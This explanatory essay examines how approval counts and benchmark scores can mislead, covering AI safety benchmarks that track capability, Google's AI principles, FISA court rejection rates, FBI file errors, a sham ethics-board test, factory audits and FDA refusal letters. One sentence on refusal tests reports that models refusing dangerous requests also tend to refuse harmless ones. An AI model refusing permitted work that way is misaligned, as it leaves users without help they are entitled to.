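Suppose one model always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another always says 95% and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.0925, which looks much better. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that used only the first term had a 20.1% correlation.

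A benchmark that correlates with capability can still measure something people care about. A patient benefits when a medical assistant makes fewer false statements, whatever the reason. But the correlation weakens the inference from a better score to a more careful company, because a lax company that trained a larger model would get much the same improvement, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The correlations also don't reveal motives. Ren and colleagues judge public relations to be one cause of safetywashing, but they did not measure this.

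In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a reader called nostalgebraist criticized the use of correlation and suggested that the slope, or how far a safety score rises as capability increases, matters more. If the most capable model scores 71 on safety and the least capable scores 70, the capability and safety rankings could match perfectly, but a company would still have almost nothing to advertise. One of the study's contributors replied that they had used correlations mainly to have a standard measure across benchmarks.

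Newer work supports the general warning and adds some complications. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, were more like the rankings on reasoning tests than those on other bias tests. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and its accuracy score would be the same either way. Yet Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score companies publish with a new commercial model.

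They also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently, so a company can often choose the one on which its model does best. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because they may differ because safety has many sides. Refusal tests also need to check how often a model refuses harmless requests, because models that refused dangerous requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too.

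*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can judge if an agent's recorded actions are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Their study also shows how easily small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, some from the same families, so the broad split between high and low correlations is more reliable than the exact percentages.

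Readers of company papers usually learn most by comparing the same model with and without a safety method, because capability differs much less between those two versions than between generations of models.

### Who decides which results appear

A company can also decide which papers its employees may publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Gemini look worse than other models, according to Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research to give Google an edge* (2025). Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), adds that some papers faced a six-month embargo and that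 researchers needed several approvals. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to wider research.

Protecting commercial secrets is ordinary business and doesn't make a product less safe. Holding back unfavourable comparisons is a bigger problem for outsiders. Suppose a company's researchers complete 100 studies, of which 30 are unfavourable. If the company publishes 60 of the 70 favourable studies and six of the 30 unfavourable ones, only 9% of the 66 published papers are unfavourable, compared with 30% of all the studies. Selective publication of drug trials misled doctors in the same way.

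The Gemini claim rests on the recollections of three former employees, so it can't show how often this happened. A company could answer it with figures on how many papers its reviewers blocked or delayed, and why. Delays matter because six months is long enough for a company to release a model before a paper about its weaknesses comes out.

### What other people can do with the work

Papers are useful whatever the company's motives, because outsiders can check them and build on them. A 2019 paper by Google researchers proposed model cards, which companies across the industry now use. Because the practice is widespread, Fortune could point out that a model card was missing.

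Some papers come with tools or data. Gemma Scope lets researchers examine the inner workings of Gemma 2, a model anyone can download, and ShieldGemma helps developers filter harmful content. In 2022, Google described a public set of translated Wikipedia biographies for checking whether translation software gets people's gender right. Google's researchers used it to show that a model using surrounding sentences as context made 67% fewer gender mistakes than earlier models. Other developers can run the same test on their own systems.

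Ren and colleagues also relied on this kind of openness, since they tested a small Gemma model along with others. If Google had kept all its models private, outsiders would have had to take its benchmark results on trust.

A company with 300 papers may have done a great deal for safety research in general, even if few of them concern its own releases. To show this, it could report how many outside groups have repeated its results or used its tools. That number would be harder to inflate than the number of papers.

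### Principles that a company could break

Outsiders can check whether a company follows a principle only if they can describe an act that would break it. Google's 2018 AI Principles listed seven aims and four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy.

The first aim was to be socially beneficial, with likely benefits that substantially exceed the foreseeable risks. Almost any product can satisfy this if the company estimates the benefits and risks itself. But one of the exclusions covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. Although the phrase "principal purpose" left room for argument over software with both military and civilian uses, some cases were clear. If Google had signed a contract to build a missile guidance system, a reader could have said that it had broken its word.

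The other exclusions were weaker. One covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, but let Google proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, which is nearly the same test as the first aim. Another covered technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The last covered surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", which Google found hard to apply.

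In 2022, Google wrote that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance and that social norms change quickly. With help from Business for Social Responsibility, an organisation that advises companies on human rights, it settled on four minimum requirements: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Reviewers also looked at the end use, the user and the possible safeguards. On this basis, they decided that the social benefit of Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images, outweighed its potential for harm. The decision was probably sensible, but because the reviewers reached it by weighing benefits against harms, the apparent ban worked more like a broad aim.

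In February 2025, Google removed the list of exclusions. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote in a company blog post explaining the new principles that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They also wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. In its progress report that month, Google added that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use every day.

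The point about general-purpose technology is a fair reason not to rely on a short list of banned applications, because no list could cover every use. But it doesn't explain why Google couldn't keep the weapons exclusion alongside broader rules. The national security argument explains that better, since defence work may include weapons.

The new principles still refer to international law and human rights, and Google still says it pursues projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Because of the removal, building a weapon would no longer break a specific published promise, though the removal doesn't show that Google has built one. Readers could notice the change because the old wording was specific, whereas a company can reinterpret a broad aim without changing the text. As with pause commitments in safety frameworks, a reader needs to know both what the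 company promises and how easily it can withdraw the promise.

### Whether a code changes decisions

Even a specific principle may have little effect on the people who build the software. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in a 2018 experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and said what they would do. The researchers told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

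The experiment is good evidence against a large effect from simply showing people a code. With 168 participants, though, it could have missed a small effect, and answers about imaginary cases may differ from decisions at work. It also didn't test a code that reviewers apply to actual products, as reviewers did at Google.

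## What approval counts showed in surveillance courts, ethics boards and factory audits

Courts, hospitals and clothing brands relied on approvals long before AI companies began publishing review counts. In a few areas, including US surveillance orders, medical research on people and factory audits, someone later re-examined the cases behind the approvals. Readers can therefore compare the approval counts with what the files or repeat measurements showed.

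### A court that refused one request in 3,000

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may secretly monitor people it suspects of spying or terrorism for a foreign power. Eleven federal judges share the work, with one on duty each week. They normally hear only the government's side, because the target doesn't know about the request.

In June 2013, after leaks about the National Security Agency's phone and internet surveillance, President Barack Obama cited judicial oversight as a safeguard. *FISA Court Has Rejected .03 Percent Of All Government Surveillance Requests* (2013) reported that the court had declined 11 of more than 33,900 requests since 1979.

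The yearly figures in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, a table from the privacy group EPIC, add up to about 33,700 applications and 12 rejections by the end of 2012. From 2009 on, the table leaves out applications that sought only a physical search. Including them brings the total to just under 34,000, which fits the news report.

The rejections are harder to count, because in some of the 12 cases the judge refused only part of the request. In one case from 2003, a judge rejected an application, the government submitted amended orders later the same day, and the judge approved them. That application appears in the table as both a rejection and an approval.

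The court refused about one request in 3,000, whichever total one uses. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained in two letters to Congress why this figure misleadingly suggested that the judges approved whatever the government sent them.

The government normally sends the surveillance court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A court staff lawyer checks it, often calls the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge, including any weaknesses. The judge then indicates whether the application is likely to succeed. After that, the government can add facts, ask for less, request a hearing, file the application unchanged, or drop it. The annual statistics counted only final applications, so they left out any changes made during this review and any proposals the government dropped.

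The court, which had just started to track these changes, found that 24.4% of matters from July to September 2013 involved substantive changes to the government's information or to the powers granted, as a result of the court's questions or actions. The official figures for all of 2013 show modifications to 34 of 1,588 applications, or about 2%. Both figures can be accurate because the official count begins after most of the changes have been made.

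The 24.4% figure also has weaknesses. It covers only one quarter, and the court was measuring its own influence while critics were calling it weak. Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call". Like a count of AI projects that reviewers changed, the figure combines small requests, such as one more paragraph of evidence, with large ones, such as halving the length of the surveillance.

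Walton also pointed out that judges had refused five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps from 2008 to 2012. That is about 0.04%, almost exactly the surveillance court's rate. The comparison suggests that the court was not unusually lenient, but both systems may have been lenient.

### Counting from the first draft

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish outcomes every year. The office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* lists the required categories, including applications submitted, orders granted, orders modified and applications denied. The report must also name any outside expert the courts appoint to advise them.

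The administrators count proposed applications, while the Justice Department still counts final ones. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both sets of figures for 2025 in a letter to Congress:

| Outcome in 2025 | Final applications | Proposed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without changes | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | none reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
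| Total | 250 | 257 |

The first column covers only applications for electronic surveillance, while the second also includes those that sought only a physical search. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the columns. The court changed about 3% of applications and refused none when counted from the final version, but it changed or refused 100 of 257 (39%) when counted from the proposed version. The 39% includes proposals that the government withdrew after learning that the judge would not approve them as written, so it captures some of the early influence that a simple stop rate misses.

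EPIC thinks modifications, denials and withdrawals in earlier years were probably also significantly higher than the Justice Department reported, but nobody can recalculate most of those years from the published totals. Applications also fell from 1,856 in 2012 to 254 in 2025, and the outcome figures don't explain why.

Even the better figures don't show whether the judges approved the right requests. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) observed that the government's annual report for 2012 included no surveillance results that might confirm or undermine the decision to allow the surveillance. Learning more required looking at the evidence behind individual applications.

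### The files behind 29 applications

The judges depend on the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to get its facts right. In 2001, after the court had raised concerns about errors in 75 applications, the FBI introduced an internal review known as the Woods Procedures. The agent requesting surveillance must keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in the application, and sign a form confirming that the file is complete. A supervisor must then check the file and sign too.

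In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported serious errors in four applications to monitor one American. He then examined a wider sample to see whether such errors were common. His staff visited eight field offices and picked 29 of more than 700 applications concerning Americans or others whom the law treats as "U.S. persons" (Horowitz, 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*).

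The FBI could not find four of the 29 files, and in three of those cases it didn't know whether a file had ever existed. The inspectors compared the other 25 applications with their files and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in every one. The applications averaged about 20 problems each, with around 65 in one and fewer than five in another.

The inspectors chose the sample by judgement, so it can't give a reliable error rate for all applications. Still, finding problems in 25 out of 25 files would be very unlikely if such problems were rare. If the 25 had been a random sample, the chance of that result would have been below 5% unless at least 89% of all files had similar problems.

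At this stage, the inspectors checked only whether each file supported the application. They did not look for supporting documents elsewhere or assess whether any mistake might have changed a judge's decision, so their findings don't establish how serious the problems were.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that, after the memorandum, the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. The department considered four of them material, meaning important enough to matter to the decision. In another 209 instances, the file lacked a supporting document but the FBI later found one elsewhere. The Inspector General's office could therefore report more than 400 failures to follow the procedures, even though the department considered only four errors material, and either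 number alone would give a reader a distorted picture.

The FBI also checked its files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 files, or about 2.6%, were missing, destroyed or incomplete. In the sample of 29, the FBI had failed to find 14% of the files, and this higher rate is another reason not to apply the sample's percentages to every application.

The FBI and the Justice Department had already been checking some applications for accuracy after the court approved them. The inspectors read 34 reports of these checks, covering 42 applications. The checkers had recorded about 390 problems in 39 of the applications, even though the field offices knew in advance which applications would be checked and had time to gather documents.

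The FBI had evidence of the problem in its own reports. But according to Horowitz, its headquarters lawyers tracked the field offices' reports only to confirm that the offices had done the checks, and nobody there analysed the results together. The reports did not class any of the 390 problems as material, but the Justice Department lawyers who were supposed to help make that judgement had not formally received the FBI's reports, which contained about 250 of the problems. Throughout this period, the FBI could have published an accurate count of completed accuracy checks, and outsiders would probably have found it reassuring.

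Inspectors checked the statements in a sample of approved applications against the files, which changed what outsiders could infer more than any of the court's totals did. A judge can question an application closely, and even narrow it, while relying on a false statement that neither the judge nor the court's staff can detect.

An inspector could settle less from an AI company's files. A statement about a suspect can be checked against a document, but an AI review also has to predict how a product will behave after many people start using it, and that prediction can be wrong even if the file is complete. Surveillance applications also go to judges who don't work for the FBI, whereas most AI reviewers work for the company that wants to release the product. Outsiders can, however, test a released AI product for faults, while the targets of secret surveillance seldom get to look for faults in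 the applications. The 2021 audit notes that courts generally have not re-examined these orders in later proceedings where the other side can respond, as they can with ordinary wiretaps.

### A fictitious device and three ethics boards

Research ethics boards decide whether a study on people may go ahead. In the United States they are called institutional review boards, and federal rules require their approval for medical studies that use federal money or involve regulated drugs and devices. Many boards belong to universities or hospitals, and others are independent businesses that charge companies to review their studies.

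In 2008 and 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested three of these businesses with a fake study. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) describes how his investigators set up a fictitious medical device company with only a mailbox for an address. They invented a gel called Adhesiabloc, supposedly for use inside women's bodies after surgery, and wrote a deliberately vague research plan. They also forged a medical licence and a CV for the lead researcher.

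The investigators chose three boards that seemed to require less initial paperwork than others. The test therefore shows what was possible at boards a dishonest company might choose, but it can't show how often ethics boards in general approve bad studies.

The first board, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved the study unanimously after asking for minor edits. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told Coast that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared the gel for sale. Coast didn't check this, although a search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

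The second board asked for the results of earlier animal tests that the plan mentioned. One of its employees later called the plan "awful" and "junk". The third board's requests included the diagram that the researcher would use to record surgical cuts. One of its members called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the vote to reject it was unanimous. The investigators did not have the expertise to answer either board's questions, so they withdrew.

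At a hearing in March 2009, members of Congress asked how Coast had missed so much. The transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), describes several problems Coast could have seen. The forged Virginia licence was dated 1990, though doctors there must renew every two years. The study plan identified only 2.5% of the gel's ingredients. Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chair, said that the chair of Coast's board had voted for the study without reading the whole plan.

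Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, said that after the committee wrote to Coast, a team needed three or four hours to work out that the company and its documents were fake. Coast could therefore have done the necessary checks all along with little effort. Dueber said that nobody had ever sent Coast a fraudulent study before and that regulations did not require such checks. He also objected that the GAO had tested only three boards when it could have chosen 40 or 50.

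He had a point about the sample, but one wrong approval can still be fairly strong evidence about the board that gave it. Suppose a good board catches 90% of dangerous studies and a poor one catches 30%. The poor board is then seven times as likely as the good one to approve a dangerous study (70% against 10%), so a wrong approval would move an undecided reader from 50% to about 88% confidence that the board is poor. The good board is three times as likely to reject the study, so each of the other boards' rejections would move the same reader from 50% to 75% confidence that the board in question is good.

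An FDA official, Joanne Less, added that a real version of the study would also have needed the FDA's approval, because the gel counted as a high-risk device. Kutz thought that a real company could have started the study after Coast approved it. Less was probably right about the law, since Kutz's written testimony describes the same FDA requirement for high-risk devices. But that safeguard depended on the company applying to the FDA, and a company willing to forge a clearance might not have applied.

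### Coast's 356 approvals

Congressman Edward Markey read out Coast's earlier record at the hearing. According to documents the company had given the committee, its board had considered 356 proposals in five years and approved all of them. Only one of the 2,492 votes cast by its seven members had been against approval.

Dueber disputed the count, saying Coast had approved more studies, and suggested that Markey might be looking at figures from its audits. He believed Coast had declined some proposals but didn't know how many. He also said it had carried out 50 to 60 audits in the previous three years, and that some had overturned earlier approvals. He promised to send the committee a full list. The figure of 356 is uncertain, though it came from Coast's own documents and its chief executive could not supply a better one.

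Even if the figure is right, 356 approvals in a row could have an innocent explanation. Researchers may revise their plans in response to a board's questions before the vote, as the government does with surveillance applications. Or the proposals may have been good from the start. As with any stop rate, what the figure means depends on how many bad proposals the board received.

If the good and poor boards from the example above never refuse a sound study, and one proposal in 100 is dangerous, the good board has only a 4% chance of approving 356 in a row, while the poor board has a 34% chance. The record would then be strong evidence that the board is poor. But if only one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, the chances rise to 73% and 90%, and the same record would be very weak evidence. Coast's customers had no way of knowing which rate was closer to the truth.

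The GAO's study did not have this problem, because the investigators knew in advance that no board should approve it. The three boards' decisions on it were therefore the most informative disclosure in this case, more useful than a list of each board's approvals would have been. The committee had such a record only for Coast, so the hearing doesn't show whether the two boards that rejected the gel also approved nearly everything else.

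Ordinary inspections had not revealed as much. The FDA had inspected Coast four times, Less told the committee. It found only minor problems on the first three visits, but after the fourth, in 2007, it sent a warning letter about misuse of a fast-track procedure. FDA inspectors usually spend a few days at a board and follow two or three studies through its records, so they could easily miss poor decisions if the board kept good records.

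The investigators also invented an ethics board and registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Stupak told the hearing that the board's president was a three-legged dog called Trooper. A real research company asked the board to approve a new site for a trial involving surgery. Jerry Menikoff, the official responsible for registration, compared the register to a telephone directory and told the committee that a listing was not an endorsement. The fictitious board had nevertheless advertised itself as "HHS approved". Anyone who counted registered boards as a sign of oversight would have included this fictitious one.

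Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* reports that after the test, the FDA sent Coast another warning letter on 14 April 2009, and Coast promised to temporarily stop taking new studies. In a statement quoted by ProPublica, Coast said it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions" about how well its members' credentials protected the system.

Reviewers inside AI companies face different pressures from Coast, which competed for customers and had even sent the investigators a coupon for a free review. A company could take a study that one board had rejected to another board. An AI product team usually can't go to a rival review department, but its reviewers have the same employer and may know the team personally. The GAO's test also relied partly on forged identities, which are a much smaller problem inside a company. A test that planted an AI project with known faults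 would have to measure whether reviewers recognise a dangerous design, since they would already know who had sent it.

### What the auditors had covered before two factory disasters

Western clothing brands often ask for audits of their suppliers' factories. Before two disasters in South Asia, auditors had visited factories and recorded results that customers could take as a sign of safety.

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000 after a local firm inspected it. SA8000 is an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety, including fire safety. Yet locked exits and barred windows trapped many workers inside. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but the blocked escape routes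 help explain why so many people died.

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The owner had added upper floors without proper permission. Large cracks had appeared the day before, but factory managers ordered people back to work. Auditors had assessed two of the factories inside, New Wave Style and Phantom Apparel, against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a programme that European retailers used. The auditors looked mainly at working conditions and did not do an engineering assessment of the building.

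These two failures would look the same in a count of audits. The Ali Enterprises audit covered fire safety, so either the certificate was wrong or conditions changed very quickly afterwards. The Rana Plaza auditors could have reported accurately on wages and working hours without learning that the building was likely to collapse. Customers could have learned of that gap from a list of what the audit left out, but finding the problem at Ali Enterprises would have required someone to return to the factory and check whether the doors opened.

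### Changing who chose and paid the auditors

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, included repeat checks. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and send a report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer to a more lenient one.

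The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups were unlikely to be due to one group starting out cleaner.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer look for a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a bad report did not cost them money. Soon after the audit, independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

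The researchers compared auditors' reports with independent measurements at factories that still used the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of the factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in factory smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

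Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They were most at risk from an honest report, because the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

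The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat checks, because an auditor can save time by inventing a reading even for a factory they have no reason to please. The result is good evidence that the whole package works, but weaker evidence that the cheapest part would work if a company adopted it alone.

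Auditors in both groups visited factories and filed reports, so a count of audits could not have distinguished the groups. A count of passes would have misled outsiders, because the old system produced more passes while its factories polluted more. If an AI company improved its reviews, its published number of failures might likewise rise at first, and a reader who compared it with a laxer competitor would wrongly conclude that the competitor was safer.

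Comparing the auditors' readings with independent measurements revealed this. Without the independent measurements, the 7% would have looked like evidence that Gujarat's factories mostly obeyed the law.

AI reviewers have no close equivalent of the legal limit on particulates. Two engineers with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an AI assistant is too willing to give medical advice. Disagreement between AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty than conflicting chimney readings are. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish factories or shut them down, whereas executives at an AI company can usually overrule its reviewers.

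## What drug, audit and nuclear regulators publish beyond counts

Investigators had to invent a medical company or read through FBI files to learn what a record of approvals didn't show. Three other American regulators routinely publish some of this kind of information. The FDA releases its reasons for refusing to approve a drug. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) describes the faults it finds in auditors' work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes regular assessments of nuclear power plants. All three also keep some findings private.

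### The letters in which the FDA refuses a drug

When the FDA approves a drug, it posts an approval package that includes its reviewers' assessments of the evidence. Many packages also contain complete response letters, which the FDA sent at the end of earlier rounds of review to refuse the application as it stood. Each letter lists the faults, most often in the evidence on safety and effectiveness or in manufacturing, and may recommend remedies. A refusal is therefore often a request for more work, like the least favourable result in Google's 2022 reviews.

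For years, outsiders could normally read an FDA refusal letter only if the drug later won approval. Even then, they had to find the drug in a database and search its review documents, as Eglovitch (2025) explains in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 letters in one place, though Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, pointed out that the vast majority were already public. Every letter concerned an application that had since been approved, so someone who read only those letters might think that companies always fix the faults.

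In September 2025 the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to release new letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details from the letters, but leaves in the company's name.

### What companies told the public about 61 refusals

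FDA employees could always read the refusal letters, so they could check what companies said about them. Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues took 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 and looked for the matching press releases. They split each letter into separate statements, so a letter that objected to a drug's safety, effectiveness and manufacturing would contain three (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*).

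Their results appeared in the medical journal BMJ as *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015). For 11 of the 61 letters, the company issued no press release, and for another 13, the press release matched none of the letter's statements. The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release in 24 cases (39%). Across all the letters, press releases matched 93 of 687 statements (14%).

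In seven of the letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug. Only one of those seven companies mentioned this in its press release.

Seven of the 61 letters (11.5%) reported higher death rates, and one of those seven companies disclosed it. Of the other 60 letters, six (10%) reported higher death rates. A reader who saw no mention of deaths from a company should therefore have lowered the estimated chance of such a finding only from 11.5% to 10%.

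Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, objected that the researchers had not separated important reasons from minor ones or shown how many of the companies had a legal duty to report to investors. They also suspected the FDA of campaigning for the power to publish its letters. The objection about minor reasons weakens the 14% figure, because a company might reasonably leave a dozen small manufacturing points out of a press release. It weakens the finding about deaths much less, and the same is true of the finding about new trials. Of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness, 13 had no matching statement in a press release. A new trial can take years, so patients and investors would both want to know about it.

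The FDA had an interest in the study's result and has since described it rather strongly, writing in 2025 that companies "often misrepresent" the agency's reasons. The study mainly measured omissions, and a company can leave out a reason without misstating the others. The agency's summary in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) is closer to the evidence. It reports that companies failed to mention 85% of the agency's safety and effectiveness concerns, which agrees with the published counts (52 of 341 matched).

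Companies disclose even less about refuse-to-file letters, which the FDA can send earlier in the process if an application is too incomplete to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. The FDA's 2025 promise covers only complete response letters.

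### An unsettled policy

The FDA has not kept that promise consistently. In April 2026 it paused publication after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Fierce Biotech reported that the agency confirmed the pause in July, then posted 14 letters within days. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause. But by 2 December the agency had posted two letters it sent in November, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

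One reason for the uncertainty is legal. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations (Eglovitch, 2026, *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law*). RAPS reported that the FDA plans to propose a rule that would give it clear authority. Another reason is staffing. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, wrote that he had decided against publication because removing confidential details would need too many staff. An AI company could give the same reason for not publishing its review files, but publishing only the outcome of each review would take much less work.

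The policy still seems to have changed what companies say. In *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, analysts told BioSpace that companies had become more forthcoming about refusals. Summit Therapeutics, which received one of the November letters for a lung cancer drug, announced that the FDA wanted statistically significant evidence that patients lived longer. It added that no approved treatment for these patients had shown this. Investors can now compare that account with the letter. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns companies that any mismatch could lead to a lawsuit, so a misleading announcement is riskier than it used to be.

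Readers still can't see the passages the FDA removes or the minutes of its meetings with companies. Those minutes might show, for example, that the FDA had warned a company about a weak trial before it began.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The FDA's files have also shown which trials companies left out of medical journals. A company must register a trial with the agency in advance if it intends to use the results to win approval, so the FDA knows about trials that turned out badly even if nobody publishes the results.

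In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials, which had more than 12,000 patients, with the journal articles about them. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such comparisons, gives these results:

| | Trials the FDA judged positive | Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 |
| Published as not positive | 0 | 3 |
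| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

Published articles covered 51 trials, 94% of which appeared positive, while the FDA's files covered 74 trials, 51% of which were positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

Missing trials account for most of the difference, but 11 articles also presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which extended the comparison to 105 trials, explains how this can happen. Some articles omitted unfavourable outcomes, and others swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Swapping can make a failed trial look successful because a trial usually measures many outcomes. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on each of ten unrelated measures, it has about a 40% chance of seeming to work on at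 least one.

Reporting may have improved for newer drugs. Companies published 14 (39%) of the 36 unsuccessful trials in the original set of 74. Subtracting the original set from the larger one suggests that they published 11 (69%) of the 16 unsuccessful trials of newer antidepressants. These figures are approximate because the two studies classified some trials differently.

To find the 22 missing trials, researchers needed a list of trials made before the results existed, because the journals alone couldn't reveal what was missing. AI companies can also run 20 safety tests and publish only the ten best results, and readers would need a dated list of planned tests to notice.

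### How the audit regulator chooses what to inspect

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. By law, it must publish a report on each inspection.

Its inspectors choose which of a firm's completed audits to review, and the firm has no say. Most of the audits they choose are ones they think have a higher risk of serious error, but they pick some at random so that firms can't predict the selection. They then read part of the auditors' working papers, interview the staff and let the firm respond to any apparent fault.

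Part I.A of the report covers the most serious faults, where the firm signed the audit without enough evidence for its opinion. The client's accounts may still be correct. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one such case, the audit of a company that makes or sells everyday consumer goods. Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of the client's business units used to record revenue, and it had tested too small a sample of revenue at one unit. Another auditor could learn from this description, and a critic could dispute it, which would not be possible with only a total.

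The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A fault. Deloitte's was three out of 64, or 5%. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 because of their risk and 12 at random, and a team that looks at emerging topics chose the other four. The PCAOB warns that the 64 are not a representative sample of Deloitte's audits.

Choosing risky audits for inspection can greatly raise the rate of serious faults that inspectors find. Suppose a firm completes 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. Serious faults occur in 20% of the risky audits and 2% of the rest, so the true rate is 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%. If inspectors choose 48 risky audits and 12 at random from the whole 1,000, they will find about ten faulty audits in 60, a rate of 17%. If they choose 30 of each the following year, the rate falls to 12% without any change in the firm's work. The rate can also be too low, because inspectors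 look at only part of each audit and may miss faults elsewhere.

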